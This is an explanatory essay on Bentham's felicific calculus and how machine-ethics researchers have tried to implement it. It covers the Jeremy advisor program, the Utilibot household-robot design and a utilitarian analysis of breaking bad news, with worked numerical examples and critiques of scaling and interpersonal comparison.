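# Bentham's felicific calculus as a basis for utilitarian machine ethics

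## How Bentham's method adds up pleasures and pains

The felicific calculus is a procedure for judging an act by adding up the pleasures and pains it tends to produce. The English philosopher and law reformer Jeremy Bentham described it in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* as a series of steps that start with one person and end with the whole community. He meant the book as the groundwork for a theory of penal law, and had it printed in 1780 but did not publish it until 1789. Bentham never used the phrase "felicific calculus", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jeremy Bentham* (2015), and some writers prefer "hedonic calculus".

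Bentham's procedure rests on the principle of utility, by which he approves or disapproves of any action according to its tendency to increase or diminish the happiness of the people whose interests are at stake. Happiness here means pleasure and freedom from pain. Bentham also held that a community is a "fictitious body" whose interest is simply the sum of its members' interests. He needs this second claim because, if a nation had some interest beyond those of its citizens, such as its honour, adding up the citizens' pleasures would leave it out.

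Philosophers now call the resulting theory hedonistic act utilitarianism. It holds that the right act is the available one likely to produce the greatest net pleasure, counting everyone affected equally. Net pleasure is total expected pleasure minus total expected displeasure across all those people. This standard is a little more demanding than the test in Bentham's first chapter, because the agent has to score every option and choose the highest. Under Bentham's test, an action conforms to utility if it tends to add more happiness than it takes away, even when a better action is available.

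Computers are good at scoring options, which is how Bentham's treatise on punishment came to interest programmers. Machine ethics is the field that tries to give machines ethical principles, or a way of finding them, to guide their decisions. Anderson and Anderson (2007) write in *Machine Ethics* that the field is concerned with whether machines behave acceptably toward human users, and perhaps toward other machines. A programmer can work top-down, by choosing an ethical theory and programming a machine to apply it, or bottom-up, by letting the machine learn from moral judgements that people have already made. *Automated Kantian Ethics* (2022), which attempts to formalise a rival theory, gives a common argument that top-down work makes the machine's verdicts easier to explain, because the programmer has to state the theory explicitly. The survey *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020)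 points out that this approach assumes people already know enough about ethics to translate it into a program.

Utilitarianism looked like the easiest moral theory to turn into a program. James Gips, in *Towards the Ethical Robot*, split a robot's task into predicting the situations its actions would lead to and evaluating how good those situations are. He granted that prediction is extremely difficult. But the ethical part was only the evaluation function, a rule that gives each situation a score, and Bentham had supplied a rule, which was to measure each person's happiness and add up the results. An article from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute goes further, describing consequentialism (the family of theories that judge acts by their results) as inherently algorithmic and predicting that machines would do the sums more reliably and impartially than people. This is surely right about the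 addition, but few moral mistakes come from adding incorrectly. Around 2004, Michael Anderson, Susan Leigh Anderson and Chris Armen put the idea into practice with Jeremy, an advisor program based on hedonistic act utilitarianism.

### The seven dimensions

Bentham gives his instructions in a few pages of chapter IV, *Value of a Lot of Pleasure or Pain, How to Be Measured*. He lists seven "circumstances" that make a pleasure or pain count for more or less. A footnote in a later edition adds the term "dimensions" for these circumstances and a verse for memorising them, which begins "Intense, long, certain, speedy, fruitful, pure".

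A pleasure or pain considered by itself, as one person feels it, has four dimensions. Intensity is how strong the feeling is, duration is how long it lasts, certainty is how likely it is to happen, and propinquity, or nearness, is how soon it will come. The economist William Stanley Jevons adopted these four unchanged in *The theory of political economy*, where he set out to treat pleasure and pain as magnitudes.

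Fecundity is the chance that a pleasure or pain will be followed by more of the same kind, and purity is the chance that it will not be followed by the opposite kind. An evening's heavy drinking gives an impure pleasure because a hangover may follow. Pains can be impure too, which is welcome, as when an unpleasant course of physiotherapy ends in easy walking. Bentham notes that fecundity and purity are, strictly speaking, properties of the act and hardly properties of the pleasure or pain itself.

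The seventh dimension, extent, is the number of people whom the act affects.

### The six steps

To judge an act, Bentham begins with any one of the people whose interests it seems to affect most immediately. The steps, in modern wording, are these:

1. Value each distinct pleasure that the act appears to produce for that person in the first instance.
2. Value each pain that it appears to produce in the first instance.
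3. Value each pleasure that appears to come after the first. These later pleasures are the fecundity of the first pleasure and the impurity of the first pain.
4. Value each pain that appears to come after the first. These later pains are the fecundity of the first pain and the impurity of the first pleasure.
5. Add up all the pleasures on one side and all the pains on the other. The balance is the act's good or bad tendency for that person.
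6. Do the same for everyone else whose interests are at stake. Add together the balances of the people for whom the act is good on the whole, add together the balances of those for whom it is bad, and set one total against the other. The result is the act's good or evil tendency for the community.

The University of Texas's online text of *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* repeats a clause in step 6. The instruction to add up the balances of the gainers appears twice before the instruction for the losers, so a reader or programmer who followed it literally would give the gainers twice the weight of the losers. The modernised version at Early Modern Texts has a single instruction to repeat the process for each person and then sum the results, which must be the intended meaning.

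### The steps as a formula

Bentham did not write his procedure as an equation. A modern reconstruction looks like this:

$$V(a) = \sum_{i} \sum_{j} s_{ij} \times I_{ij} \times D_{ij} \times p_{ij} \times n_{ij}$$

Here *V(a)* is the net pleasure of act *a*. The index *i* runs over the people the act affects, and *j* runs over the episodes of feeling it may bring each of them. The sign *s* is +1 for a pleasure and −1 for a pain, *I* is intensity, *D* is duration and *p* is probability. The factor *n* represents nearness in time. It equals 1 for a feeling that counts in full and is less than 1 for one that counts less because it is further off.

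The multiplication is part of the reconstruction. In chapter IV Bentham says only that the value of a feeling is greater or less according to each dimension. Still, multiplying the dimensions gives the results one would want, since twice the duration gives twice the value and a pleasure with no chance of happening is worth nothing.

Fecundity and purity have no symbols of their own because the inner sum already includes them as the later pleasures and pains of steps 3 and 4. *The Hedonistic Calculus*, a set of teaching notes from Lander University, gives a similar formula. It multiplies nearness, certainty, intensity and duration, then adds a second term of the same form for future feelings. The notes include a question for students about how to add purity to this formula. Purity needs no separate term once each later feeling has its own term, positive for a pleasure and negative for a pain.

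Suppose someone is thinking of giving a party. The intensities below are points on an arbitrary scale, and *n* is 1 throughout.

| Person and feeling | Intensity | Hours | Probability | Value | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host: enjoyment | 3 | 2 | 0.9 | +5.4 | +5.4 |
| Host: hangover | 2 | 3 | 0.5 | −3.0 | +2.4 |
| First neighbour: lost sleep | 1 | 2 | 0.8 | −1.6 | +0.8 |
| Second neighbour: lost sleep | 1 | 2 | 0.8 | −1.6 | −0.8 |

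If only the host is counted, the party is worth having, with a balance of +2.4. Including one neighbour in the next flat lowers the balance to +0.8, and including a second who suffers just as much lowers it to −0.8, although the party itself hasn't changed. Bentham's method accounts for extent by repeating the calculation for each person affected and adding the results. This is equivalent to multiplying by the number of people only when everyone feels the same.

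With the same figures, treating purity as an extra factor wrongly counts the hangover twice. The host's enjoyment has a 0.5 chance of being followed by a hangover, so its purity is also 0.5. Multiplying the 5.4 by 0.5 gives 2.7, and subtracting the hangover as well lowers the host's own balance from +2.4 to −0.3, which makes the party look like a mistake even for the host. The stray clause in step 6 distorts the sum in the other direction by counting the host's +2.4 twice. After subtracting the two neighbours' 3.2, the total is +1.6 instead of −0.8.

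### Whether nearness should count

Setting *n* at 1 avoids the awkward question of whether a pleasure a year away should count for less than a nearer one that is equally certain. Distance in time usually makes a pleasure less certain, but the probability already accounts for that.

Bentham counted how soon a pleasure will come separately from how certain it is. He supports the list in chapter IV by pointing to the way people value land. They value an estate by how long a man will have it, how certain he is to get it and how soon. According to the economist Tom Warke's *A Reconstruction of Classical Utilitarianism* (2000), Bentham later discounted future feelings at the prevailing rate of interest on money, because he took this rate to measure a general pain of postponement. At 5 per cent a year, the host's enjoyment of 5.4 would count for about 3.3 if the party were ten years off.

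Warke is uneasy about using one discount rate for everybody, because he thinks people plausibly have their own rates, and different ones for different pleasures. He does see why Bentham would want a figure that does not depend on who is feeling what. But a personal rate can be very steep. The notes from Lander University suggest finding people's rates by asking them to trade sooner money against later money. One student whose answers they print valued a dollar in a week the same as $110 in a year. If those answers were used directly as weights, a pleasure next year would count for less than a hundredth of the same pleasure next week.

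Programmers have tended to leave nearness out. *Macro Ethics Principles for Responsible AI Systems* (2022), drawing on the work behind Jeremy, describes a version of the calculus that multiplies only intensity, duration and probability for each person.

The case against discounting pleasures and pains merely because they come later is stronger. The price a buyer will pay for land is evidence of what the buyer wants, whereas the calculus is supposed to measure how much pleasure and pain an act causes, and a toothache next year will hurt as much when it comes as a toothache today. Waiting may be unpleasant, but that unpleasantness is a pain with its own intensity and duration, so it should be counted separately. Discounting the awaited pleasure as well would count the wait twice. Once the unpleasantness of waiting and the uncertainty are set aside, the only remaining reason to discount is impatience,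 and it is hard to see why one person's impatience should make another person's later pain any smaller.

### Warke's rival reading

Warke has a more basic complaint, that commentators have misread Bentham as defining happiness as a sum of pleasures. On his reading, happiness is a vector, a list of separate quantities for each kind of pleasure and each kind of pain. Each item on the list has a "dose", which is its expected duration in units of time, discounted for remoteness. Intensity is the weight that a particular person gives to that kind of dose. Acts can be ranked only by combining the doses with a person's weights.

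In Warke's example, two friends, Ben and Geri, choose between an exhibition of Robert Mapplethorpe's photographs, some of which offend religious feeling, and a smaller one of Ansel Adams's. The Mapplethorpe visit gives doses of 12 for pleasures of the eye, 6 for friendship and 8 for the pain of impiety. The Adams visit gives 6, 6 and 0. Ben's weights are 0.3, 1.2 and −0.5, so he gets 9 from Adams and 6.8 from Mapplethorpe. Geri, who does not mind impiety, has weights of 0.2, 0.8 and 0, so she gets 6 from Adams and 7.2 from Mapplethorpe. Warke makes each person's weights add up to 1 to build in Bentham's maxim "Everybody to tell for one, nobody for more than one". Together the friends get 15 from Adams and 14 from Mapplethorpe, so Adams is the right choice for the pair.

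The reconstructed formula lets each person have a different intensity for each episode. With Ben's and Geri's weights it gives the same 15 and 14, because a list with exact weights is equivalent to a sum. Warke differs in that he does not believe the weights are exact. He takes Bentham to deny that different kinds of pleasure share a common unit, and Bentham did write in 1822 that intensity is "not susceptible of precise expression". If so, some pairs of acts have no definite order. The order in Warke's own example depends on the exact weights. If Ben's weights are changed to 0.25, 1.0 and −0.25, which still add up to 1, Mapplethorpe wins by 14.2 to 13.5.

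This seems strained as an account of chapter IV, because in step 5 Bentham tells the reader to "sum up all the values", and in chapter I he writes of the "sum total" of a person's pleasures. But the practical point still holds. When the weights are rough guesses, a lead of 15 to 14 is close to a tie, and a program that returns only the larger number hides that from its user.

### Whom Bentham was writing for

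In paragraph VI of the chapter, Bentham concedes that nobody should expect people to work through all six steps before every moral judgement, or before every decision of a legislature or a court. He asks that they keep the process in view, and adds that the closer their actual reasoning comes to it, the closer to exact that reasoning will be. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought that past experience of how a kind of action generally turns out was enough of a guide for most everyday purposes.

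Bentham wrote mainly for legislators. In the chapter's first sentence, he describes pleasures and pains as "the instruments" the legislator "has to work with". Someone drafting a penal code needs to know how much pain a punishment must inflict to deter people, and whether that pain is in proportion to the harm the offence does. Warke likewise concludes that Bentham cared about ranking acts chiefly to show legislators and judges what to do. He follows the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart in thinking that Bentham saw the greatest happiness principle as a standard for criticising individual conduct and not as a guide to it.

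The arithmetic suits that reader better than it suits the host of a party. Warke imagines a city council deciding which of the two exhibitions to sponsor for a population consisting only of Bens and Geris. Bens lose 2.2 units if they get the exhibition they like less and Geris lose 1.2, so the council should choose Adams if at least 36 per cent of the residents are Bens. It does not have to know how any particular resident will feel on the day. The council could set a rule about late-night noise in the same way, using average figures for hosts and neighbours. It could spend months on those figures and do the sum once for thousands of parties.

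## The Jeremy program and other systems built on the method

The philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson and the computer scientists Michael Anderson and Chris Armen created Jeremy. They presented their first paper, *Towards Machine Ethics*, in July 2004 at a workshop of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) in San Jose, and a second at AAAI's symposium on machine ethics the next year (AAAI, 2005). By then they had prototypes for two theories, hedonistic act utilitarianism and W. D. Ross's theory of several duties that can override one another.

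*An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes Jeremy and explains why the team started with Bentham. They wanted a theory that passes four tests: it never calls the same action both right and wrong in the same circumstances, it has an answer for every dilemma, people can follow it, and its answers agree with the intuitions of expert ethicists. They thought hedonistic act utilitarianism could pass the first three, which a programmer needs to get any output. Most ethicists believe it fails the fourth, so the team later moved on to Ross's duties.

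### How Jeremy reaches its advice

The user describes an action and names a person it affects. The program then asks for a rough estimate of how much pleasure or displeasure the action would bring that person: very pleasurable (2), somewhat pleasurable (1), neither (0), somewhat displeasurable (−1) or very displeasurable (−2). It also asks for a rough estimate of how likely that feeling is: very likely (0.8), somewhat likely (0.5) or not very likely (0.2). The user answers both questions for every person and every action under consideration.

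Jeremy multiplies the two numbers for each person and adds up the products:

$$J(a) = \sum_{i} r_i(a) \times q_i(a)$$

Here *J(a)* is the score of action *a*, *r* is the pleasure rating for person *i*, and *q* is the likelihood. The program shows the user the action with the highest score, or all the top actions if there is a tie, since they are equally right under the theory.

Suppose a user is choosing between two actions that affect Ann and Ben. Action A has an even chance of pleasing Ann very much but will very likely annoy Ben a little. Action B will very likely please Ann a little and will leave Ben indifferent.

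| Action | Ann | Ben | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 × 0.5 = 1.0 | −1 × 0.8 = −0.8 | 0.2 |
| B | 1 × 0.8 = 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |

Jeremy recommends B. Ann would do slightly better under A, but Ben's annoyance uses up most of the gain.

### What happens to Bentham's dimensions

Jeremy has two questions where Bentham has seven dimensions.

| Dimension | In Jeremy |
|---|---|
| Intensity | Kept, as five levels of pleasure or displeasure |
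| Duration | No separate question; the user can only allow for it in the pleasure rating |
| Certainty | Kept, as three levels of likelihood |
| Propinquity | Dropped |
| Fecundity and purity | No separate question; later feelings count only if the user allows for them in the rating |
| Extent | Kept, by adding up over everyone the user enters |

Jeremy's likelihood scale has no setting for a remote risk. A user must enter a one-in-a-thousand chance of something very displeasurable as "not very likely", which Jeremy treats as a one-in-five chance.

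A bigger change is that Jeremy takes only one rating per person. The host in the earlier party example has to work out, outside the program, what the enjoyment and the possible hangover add up to. Jeremy leaves most of the work of Bentham's first five steps to the user and automates the sixth, the sum over people.

This can change the advice. If the host settles on "somewhat pleasurable" and "very likely", the party scores 0.8 for the host. One neighbour who will very likely lose a little sleep brings the total to 0, the same as having no party. If the user enters the host's feelings on separate lines, as though they belonged to two people, a very likely and very pleasurable evening scores 1.6 and a somewhat likely, somewhat displeasurable morning scores −0.5. The total with the neighbour is then 0.3, so the party scores higher than having no party.

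Accounts of the team's work disagree about whether the algorithm includes duration. The 2006 description of Jeremy leaves it out, but Woodgate and Ajmeri (2022), in *Principles for Macro Ethics of Sociotechnical Systems*, credit the 2004 workshop paper with an algorithm that also multiplies by duration. Most likely, the full algorithm includes duration and Jeremy is a simplified version, since Anderson and colleagues call the program an implementation "with simplified input requirements". They simplified the inputs in a similar way in their later work on duties, where a single level represents intensity, duration and the number of people affected.

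The missing factor matters whenever feelings last for different lengths of time. Suppose Ann's pleasure from action A lasts two days and every other feeling lasts one. If we multiply by days, A scores 2 × 0.5 × 2 − 0.8 = 1.2, which is higher than B's 0.8. A user of the 2006 version cannot account for the extra day by raising Ann's rating, because it is already at the top of the scale.

### Could such a program do better than people?

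Anderson and colleagues suggest that an ideal version of Jeremy might follow the theory better than a person can. A programmer can make it treat everyone impartially, consider all possible actions, and do the arithmetic strictly, where people only estimate. The team concludes that machines can follow the theory at least as well as people, given the same data. They argue from what programs can do in principle and do not compare Jeremy's advice with decisions that people made unaided.

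Strict arithmetic helps little in a case like Ann and Ben's, which takes a few multiplications that most people could do on paper.

Impartiality would matter more, but Jeremy is impartial only in its arithmetic. It gives equal weight to the same rating for Ann and Ben, but the user chooses the ratings. Suppose the user is Ann's friend. If the friend rates Ann's pleasure from A "very likely" instead of "somewhat likely", A rises to 0.8 and ties with B. If the friend forgets to enter Ben, A scores 1.0 and wins. The friend needn't be cheating, since people easily overlook effects on those they don't know well, and Jeremy counts only the people the user enters.

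The same goes for actions. An action C that would very likely please both Ann and Ben a little would score 1.6, twice as much as B, but Jeremy will recommend B if the user doesn't think of C. A program would need detailed information about Ann, Ben and their situation to generate C by itself, and the formula provides none of it.

The claim about an ideal version therefore applies to a machine that already has the right people, actions and estimates. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's article cites the team's work to support its optimism about machines, but Jeremy shows only that a machine can do the addition.

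A machine of this kind seems to have a more modest benefit. Woodgate and Ajmeri note that it can prompt people to think of alternative actions and of everyone those actions affect. Giving users an empty line to add another person may do more good than the multiplication.

### Why the team began with an advisor

Anderson and colleagues regard advisors such as Jeremy as a first step towards machines that follow ethical principles on their own, and they give four practical reasons for starting there. Building an advisor is a smaller job because the designer can restrict it to a particular group of users and a limited range of situations. The public will probably accept an advisor more easily because people still make the decisions. An advisor can ask its user for information that a machine would struggle to gather. It can also hand the decision back to the user when ethicists disagree about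 the answer.

Susan Leigh Anderson, in *Asimov's "Three Laws of Robotics" and Machine Metaethics*, adds a philosophical reason for building an ethical advisor rather than an autonomous ethical machine. Only the autonomous machine would require a judgement about the ethical status of the machine itself.

Some of these reasons apply better to MedEthEx, the team's later medical advisor, than to Jeremy. MedEthEx deals with one type of dilemma for healthcare workers, whereas Jeremy accepts any action and any person. Jeremy also doesn't leave hard cases to the user. Unless the totals are exactly equal, it selects one action, even when the lead is 0.1 and a slightly different guess would have reversed the result.

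The reason about information does apply to Jeremy. It also shows why the design would be hard to use in an autonomous machine, because a robot cleaning a kitchen can't wait for somebody to fill in a form before each movement.

### Utilibot, a design for a household robot

At the same symposium, Christopher Cloos's *The Utilibot Project* (2005) proposed a robot that would get its figures from sensors. Cloos was worried about safety in the home, where falls, poisoning and fires are the main causes of fatal accidents. Other designers built in fixed precautions, such as limits on a robot's movements. Cloos thought no fixed set of precautions would be enough for a robot that learns new tasks, and wanted the robot to work out which action would best protect the people around it.

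Critics had objected that nobody can calculate all the consequences of every action for everyone, for all time. Cloos replies that most utilitarians use the principle of utility as a standard of right action and do not require anyone to decide by it directly, so a robot can use a different procedure to choose. Cloos chose decision theory, under which an agent takes the action with the highest expected utility, based on the probabilities its evidence supports.

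The software, which Cloos calls the Wellnet, has four parts:

- The User Network estimates the user's health from a wearable monitor, a medical questionnaire and visible symptoms. It takes into account, for instance, how much high blood pressure raises the chance of a stroke.
- The Environment Network maps dangers in the house, such as cleaning products and wet floors.
- The Decision Network combines these estimates with the tasks the robot could do next, and gives each possible outcome a utility.
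- The Planner works out the best action for every state the robot might reach.

The utilities run from −1000 for death to +1000 for ideal vital signs. A body temperature of 108°F (about 42°C) scores −1000, and one of 104°F (40°C) might score −800. The robot would use the user's calendar and habits to pick a time to mop when the user is unlikely to walk through before the floor dries, and it can ask if it is unsure.

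The Planner's method differs from Jeremy's because it looks at sequences of actions. Such planners standardly work with an equation like this one:

$$U(s) = R(s) + \gamma \max_{a} \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\, U(s')$$

*R(s)* is the immediate reward for being in state *s*, and *T* is the probability that action *a* leads from *s* to the next state *s′*. *U(s)* is the long-term value of *s*, including the value of the states likely to follow it. The factor *γ*, between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts.

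Bentham's later pleasures and pains fit into this equation. In one of Cloos's examples, the robot is spraying cleaner on a countertop where somebody has left food. Spraying the food hurts nobody at first, but in one possible later state a person eats it. The long-term value of spraying is therefore low, and the robot should avoid it. A *γ* below 1 also restores Bentham's dimension of nearness by making later harms count for less.

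In other ways the robot is far from Bentham's calculus. Version 1.0, the only one that Cloos works out in detail, monitors a single user and scores vital signs. Version 2.0 would add pleasure and pain, estimated partly from a health questionnaire, and version 3.0 would add a second person. Until then, a visitor who slipped on the wet floor would not be counted. Version 1.0 hardly seems utilitarian, since it maximises one person's physical health.

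Cloos reports no working robot and no tests. He "sketches a potential implementation" and assumes that the robot can already move around the house, handle objects and keep track of people. The scoring would also have needed careful medical checking. Cloos has the robot give aspirin to a user who has a stroke, but aspirin can worsen a stroke caused by bleeding.

### A recipe for programmers

Woodgate and Ajmeri reviewed 60 papers to see how computer scientists had put ethical principles into software, and found far more discussion of utilitarianism than of most other principles. They advise programmers to begin by choosing a top-down, bottom-up or mixed approach, and then to define welfare, the good the software should promote, which in this case is pleasure.

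Jeremy takes as input the number of people affected and, for each person, the intensity, duration and probability of the pleasure or displeasure that each action would bring. It multiplies these three values to get each person's net pleasure from each action.

These instructions cannot be followed as written, because the inputs do not include the durations and probabilities that the program has to multiply. The instructions also omit adding up the results over people, which the program must do to compare actions. The 2024 version, *Macro Ethics Principles for Responsible AI Systems*, has the same gaps. A working program needs three figures for each person under each action, so two actions and five people require 30 figures, compared with 20 in Jeremy.

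Other programs in the survey also choose the best-scoring action, but they don't score actions by pleasure. In a program by Berreby and colleagues, the programmer gives actions weights, and an action is impermissible if another has a greater weight. Limarga and colleagues weight each action by its worst consequence and add up the weights over a sequence of actions. This departs substantially from Bentham, because a party would be scored by its worst result, however much the guests enjoyed it.

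*Computational Machine Ethics*, a 2025 survey, describes a field whose aims include telling ethical from unethical behaviour, choosing the most ethical option, and advising people or imitating their decisions. Woodgate (2025), in *Ethical Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems*, continues the work on principles by implementing them in artificial agents that must consider different people's needs.

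### Telling patients that they are dying

Post, Badea and colleagues (2022) use all seven of Bentham's dimensions in *Breaking Bad News in the Era of Artificial Intelligence and Algorithmic Medicine*, which considers whether doctors should tell patients that they will soon die, now that AI models can help predict it. They give each dimension a tentative score between −1 and 1 by hand, without a program.

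| Dimension | Score | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Intensity | −0.9 | The news is deeply distressing, though some patients fear other states more than death |
| Duration | 0 | Both the anxiety and the benefit of knowing the truth last until death |
| Certainty | 0 or below | Pain is more likely than relief |
| Propinquity | 0 or below | Pain comes soon and any relief comes later |
| Fecundity and purity | −1 | Pain is likely to lead to more pain |
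| Extent | 1, multiplied up by the number of people | Relatives suffer less when they expect the death |

The first five rows add up to −1.9 or less. Post and colleagues still conclude that telling the patient can be justified, because the benefit to relatives and others grows with their number and outweighs the rest. They cite studies in which families grieved longer and more intensely after an unexpected death.

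The conclusion is reasonable but the scoring is muddled. Duration and certainty are features of a particular pain and have no good or bad value of their own. Adding a score for duration to a score for intensity is like adding the length of a room to its width to find the area. Extent causes the most trouble because the score of 1 adds a new benefit, the relatives' milder grief, whose intensity and duration nobody has rated. The paper also states that, as far as its authors know, nobody had yet demonstrated a practical working numerical example of the calculus, although Jeremy had a fair claim to be one despite its simplifications.

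Jeremy's method gives a clearer version of the same argument. Suppose, for illustration, that telling the patient is very likely to be very displeasurable for the patient and somewhat displeasurable for each relative. Suppose also that saying nothing is somewhat likely to leave the patient anxious and confused, and very likely to give each relative a severe shock later.

| | Patient | Each relative | Total with one relative | Total with two relatives |
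|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell | −1.6 | −0.8 | −2.4 | −3.2 |
| Say nothing | −0.5 | −1.6 | −2.1 | −3.7 |

Saying nothing scores higher when the calculation includes one relative, but telling scores higher when it includes two. On these figures, extent therefore decides the matter, as Post and colleagues argue. They acknowledge that their conclusion is weakest for patients with few close relationships. They also insist that doctors must always give priority to minimising the dying patient's suffering. Bentham's method does not allow that priority, because it counts a relative's pain exactly as much as the patient's.

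Post and colleagues assume for most of their analysis that death is nearly certain, but point out that a real prediction may be wrong. For the patient with two relatives, telling the patient is better than saying nothing by 0.5 if the prediction is right. If it is wrong, and the news upsets everyone just as much, telling is worse by 3.2. On these ratings, the doctor should tell the patient only if the prediction has more than about an 86 per cent chance of being right.

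## Where the numbers come from and whether the sum can be computed

In the case of Ann and Ben, action A scored only 0.2, compared with 0.8 for action B, because Jeremy counts "very pleasurable" as 2. If Jeremy counted it as 4, A would score 4 × 0.5 − 0.8 = 1.2, B would stay at 0.8, and Jeremy would recommend A. Any value above 3.2 reverses the recommendation, even though Ann's and Ben's feelings haven't changed.

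### Setting the scale

Jeremy's five labels only rank feelings. Assigning them numbers also assumes that a very pleasurable experience is worth exactly two somewhat pleasurable ones. Doubling every rating would leave B ahead, with 1.6 to A's 0.4, but stretching only the top of the scale changes the winner.

The scale also limits how much harm a user can enter. If an action will very likely kill someone, the worst available rating is "very displeasurable", which contributes −2 × 0.8 = −1.6. If the same action will very likely give two other people a very pleasurable evening, they contribute 3.2. The total is 3.2 − 1.6 = 1.6, so Jeremy ranks the action above doing nothing.

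The ceiling is a flaw in Jeremy that Bentham's calculus avoids by counting duration. Suppose the evening gives each guest three hours of pleasure at intensity 2, or 6 points, and the death deprives someone of thirty years of mild pleasure, at intensity 1 for ten hours a day. The loss is 109,500 points, which equals the gain to 18,250 guests. A party with more guests than that would still outweigh the death, but that is an objection to the theory and would hold even if every number were correct.

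A method in *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (Kolker, Dennis and colleagues, 2023) would remove the ceiling in another way. It sorts outcomes into ranked "utility classes", so that a harm in a higher class outweighs any amount of good in a lower one. The paper draws on the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who doubts that single numbers can capture the value of every outcome. A holiday in Hawaii is worth more than an apple, but nobody can say how many apples it is worth, and an offer of 1,001 apples is hardly more tempting than an offer of 1,000. With death in the top class, no number of pleasant evenings could make up for it. But if a program compared expected harms class by class, a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal crash on the way to the party would outweigh all the guests' enjoyment.

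Spacing the intensity scale is a problem for any calculus of this type, because somebody has to say how much more intense one feeling is than another. Bentham noticed a related difficulty in an essay on lotteries, which Quinn (2013) quotes in *Bentham on Mensuration*. In it, Bentham compares the long pleasure of hoping for a prize with the brief pain of drawing a blank. He grants that it is hard to equate a feeling that matters for its intensity with one that matters for its duration, but he can't believe that the brief pain outweighs the long pleasure.

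Economists have a method for setting the spacing. Ken Binmore's *Jeremy Bentham: Ogre or Prophet?* (2011) describes how the mathematician John von Neumann measured how much people want something by the risk they will take to get it. Ann could choose between a somewhat pleasurable evening for certain and a gamble that gives her either a very pleasurable evening or a neutral one. If she starts to accept the gamble when the chance of the very pleasurable evening reaches 50 per cent, that evening is worth 2. If she starts to accept at 25 per cent, it is worth 4. To choose between A and B, the user only needs to know whether Ann would accept at less than about 31 per cent.

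This is a good way to predict what Ann will choose, but a less good way to measure her pleasure. If she dislikes gambling, she may hold out for a 50 per cent chance of the better evening even though it would feel four times as pleasant.

### Adding different people's feelings

Von Neumann's method gives each person a separate scale, and whoever does the measuring can set its zero and unit freely, as on a thermometer. The choice doesn't affect predictions of what one person will do, but it can change the result when Jeremy adds Ben's points to Ann's. If one of Ben's units equals a tenth of one of Ann's, his annoyance counts as 0.08 instead of 0.8, and A has the higher total, 0.92 to 0.8.

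Bentham knew it was not obvious that pleasures and pains could be added. Quinn reports that he wrote in his manuscripts that money, unlike pleasure and pain, divides into parts that people can count. He also wrote that "you might as well pretend to add 20 apples to 20 pears" as add the happiness of different people. Binmore notes that he called the assumption that different people's happiness can be added a "fictitious postulatum", which he had to take for granted without believing it to be literally true.

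Bentham's practical solution was to measure pleasure and pain in money. According to Quinn, he called money the direct and proper measure of the pleasure of receiving it and the pain of losing it, and the only exact measure available for other pleasures and pains. He used the offender's average daily earnings to set an exchange rate between a fine and a prison sentence. But he accepted that money might not measure the pain of an injury to someone's honour.

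A bigger limit is that people have different amounts of money. Suppose Ann would pay £100 to have action A taken and Ben would pay £20 to prevent it. Counted in pounds, A produces a net gain of £80. But if Ann is so much richer that a pound gives her a tenth of the pleasure it gives Ben, her £100 is worth only £10 of Ben's money, and A produces a net loss of £10. Bentham observed that each additional bit of wealth brings less happiness than the one before, so his theory allows for this correction. But making it requires knowing how much pleasure a pound gives Ann compared with Ben, which is the comparison that money was supposed to provide.

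The economist Lionel Robbins denied that comparisons of different people's happiness have any scientific basis. In *Inter-Personal Comparisons of Utility* (1938) he retells a story about an official in India who explained Bentham's system to a Brahmin. The Brahmin replied that it could not be right, because he was ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable. Robbins had no sympathy with this view but could think of no observation that would refute it. He concluded that treating people as equally capable of satisfaction is an ethical assumption, not a finding.

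Robbins was right that nobody can read off an exact rate of exchange between two people's feelings, but that doesn't make every comparison arbitrary. Somebody with a broken leg is in more pain than somebody with a mosquito bite, and emergency doctors rely on such comparisons. Rough comparisons are often enough for a calculus. Action A wins only if Ben's unit is worth less than a quarter of Ann's, and a user who knows them both may be confident that it isn't.

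### Harsanyi's weighted sum

The economist John Harsanyi gave an argument for adding that does without Bentham's fictitious postulate. Binmore presents it in terms of an ideal observer who makes choices on behalf of a society. Each citizen has a utility scale of von Neumann's type, and the observer, who also chooses consistently when outcomes are uncertain, takes account of nothing except the citizens' preferences. Harsanyi proved that the observer must then rank outcomes by a weighted sum:

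$$W(x) = \sum_i w_i\,U_i(x)$$

Here *W(x)* is the observer's score for outcome *x*, *U* is the utility of *x* to citizen *i*, and *w* is the weight the observer gives to that citizen's scale.

Because only the citizens' preferences matter, the observer's score can depend only on the citizens' scores. Von Neumann's theory also requires everyone, including the observer, to value an even chance of two outcomes at the average of the two outcomes' values. So when such a gamble puts every citizen's score halfway between their scores for the two outcomes, it must put the observer's score halfway too, and the same holds for any other odds. The observer's score must therefore be a weighted sum of the citizens' scores, possibly plus a constant.

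The theorem gives a reason to add utilities, but it doesn't supply the weights. For Ann and Ben, the observer chooses B with weights of 1 and 1 but A with weights of 1 and 0.1, and both choices satisfy Harsanyi's conditions. In Harsanyi's second argument, people choose a society without knowing which position in it they will occupy. If each position is equally likely, they will want the highest average utility. But to calculate that average, they must already know how being Ann compares with being Ben.

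A programmer could give everyone the same range, such as 0 for the worst outcome to 100 for the best, much as Warke makes each person's weights add up to 1. This is a defensible rule of fairness, but it requires assuming that nobody feels things more strongly than anybody else. Binmore would instead use whatever standard of comparison a culture has developed for settling everyday questions of fairness, which he thinks researchers can discover by observation. The Brahmin's reply to the official shows the danger of this approach, since the customary standard in a society divided by caste might well be ten to one.

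Harsanyi's argument also changes what is being added. *U* measures what people prefer, and people prefer many things that bring them no pleasure. A novelist may want readers to remember her work after her death, when she will feel nothing. Getting back to Bentham's sum from Harsanyi's would require assuming that people want things only in proportion to the pleasure they expect, which is false of the novelist and probably of most parents.

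### Predicting and searching consequences

Even with a reliable measure of everyone's pleasure, a program would have to find the best action. In *Why Machine Ethics?*, Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) worried that important ethical principles are computationally intractable, meaning that no computer could apply them in a realistic amount of time, because the consequences of any action are essentially limitless. They also asked how such principles could guide people if that were true.

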